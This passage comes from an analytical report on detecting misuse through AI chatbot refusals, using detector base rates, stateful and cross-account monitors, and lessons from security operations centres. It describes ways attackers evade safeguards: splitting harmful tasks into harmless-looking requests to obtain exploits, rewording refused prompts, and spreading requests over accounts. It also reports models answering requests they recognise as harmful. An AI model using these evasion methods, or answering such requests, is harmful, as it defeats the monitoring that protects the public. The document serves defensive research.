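| Traces, looser setting | 94.1% | 5.44% | 17 |
| Traces, stricter setting | 80.2% | 0.98% | 82 |

The mismatched division gives 18.6, which happens to be close to the figure for traces but is more than double the figure for chunks. The rate for benign chunks is so high mostly because the probe flagged many of those in harmful traces. At the looser setting, it flagged 21% of them, compared with 0.80% of chunks in wholly benign traces. When Alfano and colleagues inspected some of the benign chunks in harmful traces by hand, many appeared to contain harmful content that the labelling model had missed.

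At the stricter setting, the probe flags about 80% of harmful traces and about 1% of harmless ones, almost the same rates as the refusals in the invented example. So if one trace in 100,000 were harmful, about one flagged trace in 1,200 would be harmful, or one in 5,800 at the looser setting. In the test set, about 93% of the same probe's flags at the looser setting were correct, because 45% of the traces were harmful.

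Real traffic also seems harder than the test set average. On deployment traces, the stricter setting caught 72.7% of harmful traces and flagged 1.32% of benign ones, a likelihood ratio of about 55.

The false positive rate depends heavily on who is using the model. At the looser setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 benign sessions of ordinary coding work, but 5.73% of 750 benign requests about cybersecurity. The rate was higher for the cybersecurity requests even though the probe has only one chance to make a mistake on a single request and many during a long coding session. Security workers would receive a disproportionate share of the false flags, as they probably do of refusals.

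Another comparison in the paper suggests that the best detector for blocking may not be the best one for evidence. On single cybersecurity requests at the stricter setting, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful ones and flagged 2% of the benign ones. Kimi K3, a general language model that the researchers used as a classifier, caught 57.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 0.13% of the benign ones. On these figures, a flag from Kimi K3 is more than ten times as informative as one from the probe. However, 0.13% of the 750 benign requests is one request, so one more false alarm would halve that advantage.

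The word "harmful" in these results describes the text, not the person who wrote it. Nearly half of the test traces came from an automated attacker the researchers built or from companies that supplied test material, and nobody behind those attacks wanted to break into a real system. A probe that matched every label would still flag all of the harmful ones, and a reviewer would have to find out whether the sender was a criminal or a tester.

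### The harmful requests that a refusal log leaves out

A refusal log omits the harmful requests that the model answered, which are the ones most likely to have helped somebody do harm. Anyone who studies only the log therefore has a sample biased by the model's decisions about what to refuse.

A log of refusals can miss only a small share of harmful requests. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful answer to about 0.5% of the clearly harmful test requests. Through the API, without the website's instructions, it did so for about 5%. These were single, fairly blunt requests, and the production safeguards would have stopped some of the answers. In longer conversations, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes helped before it knew what the user wanted. It was also slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic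 or historical exercise, so people who learn to add such a framing may not appear in the log.

Trajectory Labs' testers showed how a careful attacker can avoid refusals. When they said they wanted a working exploit, the safeguards blocked them. In ten sessions, they instead split the job into small requests that were each defensive or educational, without revealing the target or the overall aim, and Fable 5.1 answered. They got an exploit in four of those sessions, though each time they needed a weaker model for the critical steps. A refusal log would include the requests in which they stated their purpose but not the ones that led to an exploit.

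Models can also answer requests they recognise as harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, asked several chat models to classify prompts as harmful or not, and separately checked how they replied to the same prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Both models are now old, and newer ones behave far more safely according to their system cards, but the finding still supports running a separate classifier on answered requests.

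Some replies refuse one part of a request and answer another. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection but gave specific details on how to inject more safely. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many such replies as failures, although many also discouraged drug use. Software that searches for refusal phrases would count the same reply as a success.

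The selection problem also makes comparisons over time unreliable. If a company switched to a model that refuses fewer malicious requests, as Opus 5.5 did in Anthropic's agent tests, its log would shrink and the service would seem safer. A policy change can have the same effect. Anthropic's current rules let Fable 5.1 find vulnerabilities in code, so it won't necessarily refuse a request to do so, whoever makes it.

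Sampling answered requests at random would correct the bias in principle, but harmful ones are too rare for it to work well. In the invented service, 20 of the 9.9 million accounts that the model never refused are harmful, or about one in 495,000. Harmful plans are nearly 400 times more common among the refused accounts, which is the best argument for reviewing refusals, even though they are a poor sample of harmful users.

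### Does catastrophic harm make low precision acceptable?

One reply is that precision hardly matters when the harm is large enough. If one of the 80 refused planners intends to kill hundreds of people, few would object to spending 104 hours of review per planner, or a few thousand dollars of staff time, to find that person.

The need to avoid missing harmful requests is a convincing reason to block answers, even if some of the blocked requests are harmless. The commentary on Fable 5 accepts that the great majority of requests are not malicious, but still finds it understandable that Anthropic puts avoiding misses first. Users blocked by mistake get a weaker model for that query, and the commentary argues that without such safeguards they would have had only the weaker model all along. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic similarly chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works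 to reduce its classifiers' false positives.

Review is different because a reviewer has to recognise a planner to find one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers pick out 90% of the planners and 2% of the harmless people. Every week they would pass on 72 planners and 2,000 harmless people, so one in 29 of the people passed on would be a planner. Even that accuracy is probably better than reviewers could manage with five minutes per account. Making 2,000 mistakes a week may be acceptable if the next step is a closer look by a specialist, but if it is a police visit, the service would send police to more than 100,000 innocent people a year.

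The appeal to catastrophe also covers fewer refusals than it seems to, because most kinds of refused request could not lead to mass death whatever the user intended. It supports reviewing refusals about pathogens or explosives, but gives little reason to review those about song lyrics or a neighbour's wifi password. Reviewing only the dangerous subjects is much less work, but it doesn't guarantee that a larger share of the reviewed refusals will come from people who mean harm, because models also misread harmless questions most often in sensitive subjects. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports that the model refused 0.23% of harmless test prompts, mainly those about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

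Without some limit, the argument would also justify reading everyone's conversations. The 20 planners whom the model never refused might be the most dangerous, since they were careful enough to avoid a refusal. Finding them by hand would take about 825,000 hours a week, or 41,000 hours for each. Someone who accepts 104 hours per planner but rejects 41,000 has agreed that precision matters even for catastrophic harm, and the remaining question is how much precision to require. That depends on the reviewers' time, the harm a false alarm does to the person flagged, and whether staff would prevent more harm by spending the same hours on requests that the model answered.

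## Do repeated refusals say more than a single one?

Repeated refusals are stronger evidence than a single one if the refused requests resemble each other. A model can easily misread a harmless question once, but it is less likely to misread five different wordings of it, so someone who keeps rewording a refused request probably does want what the model is withholding. Repetition therefore helps to rule out false positives, where the model misread the request. It does much less to rule out benign triggers, where the person had an innocent reason, because a novelist who wants a realistic bomb recipe may reword the request as stubbornly as someone who plans to build the bomb.

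Refusals of unrelated requests are weaker evidence. Someone who uses a chatbot all day will get more mistaken refusals than someone who opens it twice a week, so the number of refusals partly measures how much a person uses the service.

### How a detector counts similar refusals

A detector that keeps a history must be able to tell whether two requests are for the same thing. It can use an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the chatbot refuses a request, the detector stores the request's embedding with the time and the account's ID. It then compares that embedding with those of the account's earlier refused requests, for example by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

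Suppose a detector flags an account if the model refuses three requests within seven days and the latest scores at least 0.85 for similarity to each of the other two. On Monday a user asks how to disable a certain make of burglar alarm, and the model refuses. On Tuesday it refuses a reworded version, which scores 0.91 against Monday's. On Wednesday it refuses to reproduce some song lyrics, but that request scores only 0.10, so it doesn't count. On Friday the user rewords the alarm question again, and the model refuses. This version scores 0.88 and 0.90 against the two earlier ones, so the detector flags the account.

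A low similarity threshold treats every question about alarms as the same question, while a high one misses real paraphrases. A long time window catches people who spread out their attempts, but it also gives heavy users more time to accumulate mistaken refusals. The detector should probably count exact copies once, since a developer's software may resend a refused request automatically.

Computer security teams have long looked for attacks spread out over time, and a similar approach can protect image classifiers. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) studies attackers who want to alter a picture slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier has to send it thousands of slightly different versions of the picture and watch how the label changes. The sequence looks unusual even if each picture in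 it looks ordinary.

Chen and colleagues' detector stores an encoding of every picture an account sends, which takes less space than the picture and carries less privacy risk. For each new picture, it finds the 50 most similar earlier ones and flags the account if their average distance from the new one is too small. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger it. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered 288 detections on average and the other 6,377. If a company closed the attacker's account at each detection, the attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one doctored picture.

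Refused requests are a harder case because they give the detector far less evidence. The attacks on the image classifier took about 15,000 and 325,000 queries on average, while a person rewording a question may stop after five. The 0.1% figure also depends on the assumption that harmless users send unrelated pictures in random order, but real people send several photos of the same dog, and they also reword questions. *Blacklight* (2020), which describes a later detector, criticises the original for resetting after each detection. The original caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, which left it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts.

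Zhang and colleagues, who proposed watching for near-copies of refused requests to chatbots, also suggest watching for a rapid shift in a session's apparent purpose, such as from ordinary questions to running code or reaching sensitive data. In their example, a user asks a company's travel assistant for a hypothetical phishing email, supposedly for security testing. After several refusals, the user gradually steers the assistant towards malicious content. The later requests may no longer resemble the first, so a similarity count could miss them. But a programmer who reads documentation and then runs code also changes intent quickly, and they don't test how often either signal would flag ordinary work.

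### Three similar refusals among ten million accounts

In the invented service with 10 million weekly accounts, 100 of them harmful, one in 1,250 accounts with a refusal was harmful. If the detector finds a pattern of three similar refusals in 40 of the 100 harmful accounts and in 1 in 10,000 of the others, it flags 40 harmful accounts and about 1,000 harmless ones. One in 26 flagged accounts is then harmful. At five minutes each, reviewing all 1,040 takes about 87 hours a week, compared with 8,340 hours for every account with a refusal.

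The detector has lower recall than a rule based on a single refusal, missing 60 of the 100 harmful accounts instead of 20. The result also depends heavily on how often harmless people show the pattern, as the next table shows. The detector finds 40 harmful accounts in every row.

| Harmless accounts with the pattern | All accounts flagged | Share that are harmful | Review hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
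| 1 in 1,000 | 10,040 | 1 in 251 | 837 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,040 | 1 in 26 | 87 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 140 | 1 in 3.5 | 12 |

A single refusal had a likelihood ratio of 80. If three refusals were independent evidence, their combined ratio would be 80 × 80 × 80, or 512,000, and about 84% of the flagged accounts would be harmful instead of 4%.

Multiplying like this is valid only if, among harmless people, one refusal makes the next no more likely, and the same holds among harmful people. Write R1, R2 and R3 for the first refusal and two further refusals of similar requests. The probability that a harmless account shows all three is:

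P(R1, R2, R3 | not H) = P(R1 | not H) × P(R2 | R1, not H) × P(R3 | R1, R2, not H)

If the refusals were independent, each would have a 1% chance of happening to a harmless account, and only one such account in a million would have all three. But whatever caused the first refusal, perhaps an alarming word or a sensitive subject, is usually still there when the person asks again. Suppose that after each refusal there is a 10% chance that a harmless person tries a similar request and the model refuses that too. The product is 1% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000, which is the figure in the example. For harmful accounts, 80% × 71% × 71% gives about 40%. The first refusal multiplies the odds that an account is harmful by 80, but the second and third multiply them by only about 7 each.

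*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) gives some evidence that rewording often doesn't help. The study tested small language models that organisations can run on their own computers. The models refused more often when a request came with a statement invoking the authority of a lawyer or a supreme court, and paraphrasing the statement didn't remove the effect. With two wordings of the lawyer statement, the Llama model refused 11 and 12 of 200 requests, while the Apertus model refused 34 with the original wording and 57 with the paraphrase. These are totals, so they don't show whether a model refused the same requests each time. The results do suggest that a lawyer who explained their job after a mistaken refusal could make the next refusal more likely.

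### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking pieces

Counting refusals can also miss people who avoid them by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, as Trajectory Labs' testers did. To detect this, a monitor has to consider the requests together, including the ones the model answered.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a monitor that scores each request for harm and keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests. Another model then classifies the user as harmful or not based on those requests together. Because the monitor keeps the most suspicious requests rather than the most recent, a user can't push them out by sending ordinary ones.

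The study measured the monitor by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing). With Llama-3-70B as the judge, reading the stored requests together raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller Llama Guard, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a history may help little if the model can't connect the requests in it. Users who mixed in many harmless requests could still raise the false positive rate considerably.

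Splitting a task doesn't remove every refusal. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% of the harmful questions when asked directly and 42% of the smaller questions made from them. More than half of the smaller questions went unanswered, so someone using this method might still leave a record of repeated refusals. That model is old, though, and a newer one might refuse a different share.

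Also in 2025, a team led by Yueh-Han Chen proposed sequential monitors, which reassess a task as each new request arrives. The team split harmful agent tasks into sequences of harmless-looking subtasks and credited a monitor for raising a flag no later than the step that made the harmful goal achievable. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) retested those monitors alongside others in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Their benchmark has about 6,200 records of AI agents at work, including 582 harmful tasks split into a median of seven requests.

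Pramod and colleagues also checked whether each flag came at a useful moment, after the agent's first harmful commitment but before it completed the harmful goal. The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor, at thresholds that flag at most 10% of benign records. The thresholds for the last two columns may differ.

| What the monitor does | AUC | Harmful tasks flagged | Flagged at a useful moment |
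|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Uses the basic 2025 sequential prompt | 0.945 | 94% | 14% |
| Uses the 2025 prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 0.958 | 95% | 26% |

Reading the whole conversation helps a monitor find harmful tasks. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often at a preparatory step that did no harm by itself. An early flag is a problem if it stops an agent's work, but less of a problem if it only sends a record to a reviewer.

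The 10% limit on benign flags is very loose for a large service, where nearly all cases are benign. Gemma 4 also wrote the agents' messages and simulated their tool results, so the test conversations may be easier to sort than real ones.

The benchmark includes 1,644 records in which the agent refuses partway through a harmful task. When the agent refused at what would have been its first harmful action, monitors that judge its actions flagged 28–48% of the records on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong. A company looking for misuse by users might count them as correct, since the user was pursuing a harmful task. But all the records come from harmful tasks, so they can't show how often a monitor would flag a harmless request that the model refused by mistake.

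For all but one of the models tested, the monitor that evaluated the tasks together gave the refusal messages average scores between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. It seems to treat a refusal as a sign of danger in itself. A company that counted the refusal and the monitor's flag as separate evidence would partly be counting the same thing twice.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) argues for tracking what users have obtained separately from what they seem to intend, because people can easily disguise their intentions. To track what users have obtained, experts list the components that a harmful project needs, and a language model checks which of them appear in the assistant's replies in each session. A detector adds these to a running list for each user and flags anyone who has collected enough components of one project. Repeated requests add nothing to the list, and neither do refusals that give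 the user nothing, so three such refusals would leave it unchanged.

Whether that is a fault depends on the detector's purpose. It looks for people the assistant has already helped, which may be more urgent than finding people the assistant refused. But it would never flag someone who gets three refusals and then finds the answer elsewhere.

On 336 test scenarios, judging each session separately found 44.6% of attacks, while Magnet, which uses history across sessions, found 75.0%. The history didn't make each flag more reliable in this test, as precision was 96.2% for separate sessions and about 95% for Magnet. The test set was balanced between attacks and other scenarios, so precision would be far lower on a real service, where attacks are rare.

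### Who else produces a run of refusals

People with harmless requests have good reason to reword them after a refusal, because rewording often works. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested models on 2,000 prompts that sounded risky but were meant to be harmless, with five paraphrases of each. Models sometimes accepted one wording and refused a close paraphrase. GPT-4o mini refused 3.8% of the prompts and Llama 2 13B refused 62%. Newer models refuse harmless requests less often, but a user who learned to reword on an older chatbot may still do it.

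*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who asked ChatGPT why it was qualified for a job in a student residence. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how they could answer the question themselves and got an outline, followed by a sample answer. ChatGPT refused because of what it could do, not for safety, but a person with a harmless question about medicine or explosives would probably react similarly. Another student in the study insulted ChatGPT after a refusal and left. The row of the earlier table that applies to a real service would depend largely on how many harmless people give up and how many try again.

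People also repeat requests that the model has answered, because they want a better answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives the example of a user who asked for prompts for designing phone wallpaper, got some, and sent the same request again with the word "Best" added. A detector that counted every similar request, including those the model answered, would flag many users like this.

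If a business sends all its customers' requests through one account without user IDs, three customers who ask the same harmless question can look like one person who keeps asking it. Comparing requests for similarity helps somewhat, since unrelated questions from different customers won't match. But if the business adds the same long instructions to every request, all the requests may look alike unless the detector compares only the words the customers typed.

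### Linking accounts

Determined users can spread their requests over several accounts so that no single account has enough refusals to stand out. A company can respond by comparing requests from all its users. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this. It scores each request for suspiciousness and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If the most suspicious requests in a group reach a high enough total score, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

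In simulated traffic with 100 times as many benign conversations as harmful ones, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of benign conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate. The advantage narrowed as benign traffic grew, and a real service would have far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one.

Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, using 1,159 user IDs. They tended to reuse variants of the same attack after changing IDs, so the monitor flagged them more often as related requests accumulated across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. This suggests that a repeated request from a new account can be more informative than another in the same conversation, at least with professional attackers. The testers also found that ambiguous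 requests stayed in the clusters too long and caused many false positives. In response, the researchers removed duplicates and had the monitor read only the most suspicious requests in each cluster.

Clustering links requests but doesn't show that one person sent them. After a shooting in the news, thousands of people might ask how the attacker got the weapon. ChatGPT would refuse all of these very similar requests under OpenAI's new rule against reconstructing past attacks. A detector that counted matches across accounts could wrongly flag them as a coordinated campaign.

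Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts to a person through payment methods, device fingerprints (combinations of technical details that identify a phone or computer), login tokens and internet addresses, which are harder to spread over many accounts than user IDs. They leave testing this to future work. Some of these identifiers also link different people, since a family may share a payment card and a student residence may share an internet address. Even perfect linking would cover only one company's users. Someone who tries the same request once on each of three companies' chatbots leaves a single refusal with each, so none of the companies has repeated refusals to count.

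## How do security teams handle floods of alerts about attacks that failed?

Security teams mostly log failed attacks and try to avoid having people review them. They let software block the most common attacks, and they try to write detection rules that raise an alert only if an attack seems to have worked. They make exceptions for failed attempts that are unusually dangerous or that suggest an attacker is already inside the network.

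Security teams that handle alerts are usually called security operations centres (SOCs). Many of their alerts come from software that checks network traffic against thousands of rules, each describing a possible sign of attack. Anyone on the internet can send hostile traffic to an internet-facing computer, and nearly all of it fails. SOCs therefore have much the same problem as an AI company that wants to review refused requests, and they have been working on it for decades longer.

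### 115 million alerts in Illinois

Yang and colleagues collected 115.6 million alerts from the Illinois supercomputing centre, covering 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022. The centre had more than 17,000 users and a nine-person SOC. Its monitoring software raised an average of about 135,000 alerts a day until August 2020, and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. By then the centre had better rules and had begun to block some attacks automatically. The earlier average also includes early 2018, when a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) was scanning the centre heavily.

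The researchers' breakdown by cause (0.01% true attacks, 27% attack attempts, 49% benign triggers) covers only the later 14.4 million alerts. They counted an alert as an attack attempt if the automatic blocker had stopped its source and they found no legitimate explanation. The blocker acts only on patterns it recognises with high confidence, so 27% is a minimum. About 97% of these attempts were scans, in which a machine tries one address or port after another to see what responds. Most of the rest involved password guessing or suspicious remote-login software.

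The benign triggers had more varied causes. Security firms helping the centre test its defences set off 2.7 million alerts, mostly by checking for a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of Java software. Another 2.6 million were reports of faults in the logging itself. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocker but had not documented. In the same way, safety testers could easily top a list of the chatbot users refused most often.

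The 0.01% figure depends heavily on one attack. Three successful attacks produced 1,114 alerts, and 1,101 of them came from the database break-in of November 2021, mostly because the attacker used the captured server to try logging in to other machines. Another of the three, in which someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, set off a single alert on a day with almost 25,000. If the database attacker had been quieter, the share of alerts from true attacks would have been close to zero, even though the number of attacks would have been the same.

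Network alerts led the SOC to seven of the eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Users noticed two of the other four, and other people or tools found the remaining two. One of these four set off two alerts, but they were unrelated to the attack. In three of the four, the intruder stole a small amount of data or sent a few phishing emails, which hardly shows up in network traffic. In the fourth, the intruder mined cryptocurrency. The SOC then wrote a rule to detect mining, which caught a later miner. An AI company could similarly learn from harmful requests that its model answered.

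The data leave out alerts from software on individual machines, so the SOC's real total was higher. Attacks were also harder to spot on the centre's open network than they would be behind a strict firewall, because legitimate users may connect from anywhere in the world.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

Analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) mostly used "false positive" to mean a benign trigger, which is an alert that correctly detects something but has a legitimate explanation. The researchers surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centers (SOCs) and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. One analyst told them that 99% of alerts are false. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed.

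Two examples from the interviews show the difference. One SOC had a rule that detected outdated versions of Java. It was right every time, but it produced a flood of benign triggers because many companies run old versions. Another rule looked for "drop table", a command that deletes part of a database. One customer sold a piece of furniture by that name, and every sale set off an attack alert that was a false positive in the strict sense.

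Earlier researchers called failed attacks "irrelevant positives", meaning attacks that the software identified correctly but that didn't achieve their aim. Alahmadi and colleagues object to grouping these with benign triggers, because the attacker did mean harm. In practice, people don't always keep the categories separate. One engineer explained that if a customer already knows about the activity behind an alarm, the customer will call it a false positive. A SOC's "false positive rate" may therefore combine mistakes, known exceptions and failed attacks. An AI company that reported what share of its reviewed refusals were "false" would have the same problem, unless it explained how it had classified requests from people with harmless purposes, such as novelists.

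Analysts often need to know what is happening in their organisation to recognise a benign trigger. One team saw a huge amount of unusual network traffic, and the networking staff sitting next to them couldn't explain it. It came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the SOC. A reviewer at an AI company usually knows far less about the person behind a refused request than these analysts know about their organisation, and has no nearby colleague to ask.

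### Rules that wait for an attack to succeed

A security operations center (SOC) can cut its work by raising alerts only about attacks that succeed. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen and Zambon (2025) studied the rules that raise alerts at a commercial SOC, using 390 days of data from two customers, an educational institution and an IT company. The rules raised about 30 million alerts, and the SOC reported 42 incidents, about one per 700,000 alerts. Analysts didn't have to read every alert, because the total includes those from rules the SOC had suppressed as too noisy.

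This SOC calls something an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded. Teuwen and Zambon count nearly every other alert as unnecessary work, including most alerts about failed attacks. Their results therefore show how much work such alerts cause, but not whether some of the failed attempts would have been worth knowing about, because those alerts were classified as unnecessary from the start.

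One of their examples is a rule for ColdFusion, a program for running websites. The original rule raises an alert whenever someone requests the administrator's page, even if the website doesn't use ColdFusion and the request would have no effect. The researchers replaced it with two rules. The first marks the connection without raising an alert, and the second raises one only if the server then responds with code 200, which suggests that it granted access.

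An AI company could copy this design by logging every refusal but raising an alert only when the same account later gets an answer to a similar request. That would direct reviewers to people who may have obtained what the model had withheld. It would also flag people who reworded a harmless question after a mistaken refusal. A chatbot's reply has no status code to show whether it gave the person anything dangerous, so a second classifier would have to judge that.

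The researchers measured how much work such checks save by comparing rules that detect similar threats but differ in design. They used regression to estimate how much each design feature adds to or subtracts from a rule's daily number of unnecessary alerts. The baseline in the table is the estimate for a rule with none of the features they studied.

| What the rules detect | Rules compared | Rules that check for success | Baseline alerts a day | Change if the rule checks for success |
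|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the Log4j flaw | 9 | 2 | 7.45 | −2.71 |
| Websites that infect visitors | 19 | 2 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Infected machines contacting an attacker | 19 | 15 | 0.18 | −0.19 |

The study's main figure, a reduction of 36% (2.71 out of 7.45), comes from the first row and rests on two rules out of nine. The saving in the second row is proportionally larger but amounts to one fewer alert per rule every 25 days. In the third row, the saving is bigger than the baseline, which would leave a negative number of alerts, and the model fitted this group poorly in the researchers' own test. Three other groups had too few rules that checked for success to allow a comparison. All three estimates show a reduction, so checking for success probably does reduce work, but 36% is a rough estimate of how much.

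The figure was much larger in a live test. An analyst at the SOC rewrote some of its noisiest rules using all the design principles in the study, and over 27 days the new versions raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the old ones, a drop of 98%. We can't tell how much of that drop came from checking whether attacks succeeded. On a public set of recorded attacks, the new rules still detected every successful attack that the old ones had found. They deliberately ignored a failed brute-force attack that had previously set off 46 alerts, so a team that wanted to know who was attempting attacks would have lost useful information.

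### Failed attempts that still deserve an alert

Teuwen and Zambon allow two exceptions to the rule that only successful attacks matter. One is for attempts that carry a very high risk. The risk may be temporary, as it is before anyone has fixed a newly discovered flaw, or it may last because a flaw is easy to exploit and the damage would be severe. When a temporary risk passes, somebody has to remember to change the rule back.

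Refused requests about pathogens would be an obvious candidate for the lasting kind. The temporary kind would include failed attempts to use a new jailbreak that is circulating. Until the company finds a dependable defence, these attempts may be worth reviewing because a slightly different version could work the next day.

The other exception is for a failed attempt that suggests an earlier one succeeded. Scans from outside computers are routine, but a scan from one of the organisation's own machines may mean that someone has taken the machine over, even if the scan finds nothing. The first alert about the Illinois break-in was of this kind, and it came two minutes after the attacker got in.

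Refused requests that fit this description are harder to find because most chatbot users are outsiders. One example would be a sudden request for malware from a bakery's account that had only been used to write menus, which would suggest that someone had stolen the bakery's password. Blocked actions fit better. A coding agent already has access to the programmer's files when the software stops it, so its attempt comes from the inside, though the agent may only have been overeager.

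### Ways to thin out the alerts

Automatic blocking handles the easiest cases. The Illinois centre's blocker dealt with 6.5 million of the 14.4 million later alerts (45%) without involving an analyst. That still left almost 13,800 a day, or about 1,500 for each member of the SOC. Yang and colleagues also found legitimate explanations for about 2.5 million (39%) of the alerts the blocker handled, even though the centre had designed it to act only on patterns it was sure about. A block, even by a careful system, was therefore fairly weak evidence that anyone meant harm.

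Blocking by mistake can also do damage. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 people who write or manage detection rules at nine organisations. One government organisation had recently switched from a system that blocks traffic to one that only raises alerts, partly because the old one kept dropping legitimate connections. A shipping company chooses between blocking and alerting for each rule, and changes a rule from blocking to alerting if it misfires too often. Chatbot operators can't easily rely on alerts alone for dangerous subjects, where an answer given in error could do more harm than a refusal.

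An "informational" rule, which records an event but isn't meant to start an investigation, is the closest thing in a SOC to a plain log of refusals. About 9,000 of the 290,000 rules that Teuwen and Zambon examined were informational. Analysts turn to those records when they search for hidden threats or when another alert gives them a reason to look. An informational rule would have suited the five scans that preceded the Illinois break-in.

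Throttling limits how often a rule can raise an alert, for example to one a minute for each source. In the Log4j group, it reduced the estimated number of unnecessary alerts by 99%, from 7.45 a day to 0.06. Six of the nine rules in that group used it, so this estimate is better supported than the one for checking success. Throttling had no clear effect among rules that detect scanning, but only two of those 21 rules used it. An analyst who gets one alert instead of a thousand can still look up the other 999 events in the ordinary traffic log. Yet Teuwen and Zambon estimate that 96% of the rules in two widely used collections don't throttle their alerts.

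Grouping similar alerts lets an analyst judge them together. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a system that groups alerts by comparing the commands that started the suspicious programs. The system's developers report a sixfold improvement in the ratio of useful alerts to noise, based on tens of millions of alerts from customers.

Grouping can also destroy information. When an attacker scanned 200 machines at the Illinois centre, the monitoring software produced one summary alert without listing the machines, so only 7.5 million of the 14.4 million alerts identified the target. Yang and colleagues matched each alert to that day's connections in the traffic logs, which expanded the alerts to 49 million and raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000. The centre deletes those logs after two years because they take up so much space, after which nobody can repeat the matching.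 An AI company that stored "five refusals about explosives" and deleted the wording would also be unable to recover the details. OpenAI's investigators would have had the same problem with the plan against Takaichi if the wording had been deleted.

The crudest method is to switch off noisy rules, and it works well. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, studied 24.5 million alerts from about five weeks at an educational institution. No real incident occurred in that time, so they used a version of the data with ten recorded attacks mixed in, which added 616 alerts. Switching off rules as security operations centers normally do removed 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts, which would leave roughly 100,000.

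A rule that is switched off can't catch attacks, and the people who switch it off may not notice what they have missed. All 17 people whom Vermeer and colleagues interviewed judged a rule by how many alerts it raised, and 16 mentioned false positives, but only three mentioned missed attacks. Analysts notice a noisy rule immediately, while they may never learn of an attack they missed. At one SOC, a supplier's new rule treated an outdated but still common way of sharing files as malicious and overwhelmed the SOC's systems. Switching off old rules is tempting but risky, because 10 of the 42 incidents in Teuwen and Zambon's data came to light only through rules that nobody had updated for more than two years.

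Software can also rank or classify the alerts that remain. Teuwen and colleagues tested DeepCASE, a machine-learning system that considers each alert together with earlier alerts about the same machine. It compares this sequence with groups that analysts have already labelled, and if it finds no match, it passes the alert to a human. It performed worse when attacks were rarer in the data, and this rarity mattered far more than the size or variety of the data. Switching off noisy rules first improved the results because attacks then made up a larger share of the remaining alerts. A company training a system to pick out the dangerous cases among refused requests would probably have the same problem, because those cases would be rare and mostly unlabelled.

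A simpler approach is to give each alert a risk score, which is higher if the alert concerns an important machine. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) cites a SOC whose true positive rate (apparently the share of its alerts that were real) rose from 7% to 33% after it adopted this method, and another whose false positive rate fell from 78% to 48%. SOCs where the method failed are less likely to have published their numbers. Yang and colleagues suggest looking for rare combinations of alerts on one machine. All three successful attacks they could test produced such combinations, though three is too few to show how well the method works in general.

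### Language models as first reviewers

Language models now do some of this work in real SOCs, mainly by gathering evidence and drafting reports. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where two of them worked shifts as analysts. They built an assistant that reads an alert, searches the logs, identifies the machine and its owner, and drafts a report. It has read-only access. Other analysts could choose to use it during the last four months of the study.

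The analysts reused the assistant's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, which shows that they accepted it but not that it was right. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per alert. That figure is uncertain because it relies on analysts' estimates of how long the work took by hand, and people aren't very good at estimating this. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts trusted the assistant more when it laid out its evidence in the format they already used, because they could check it quickly.

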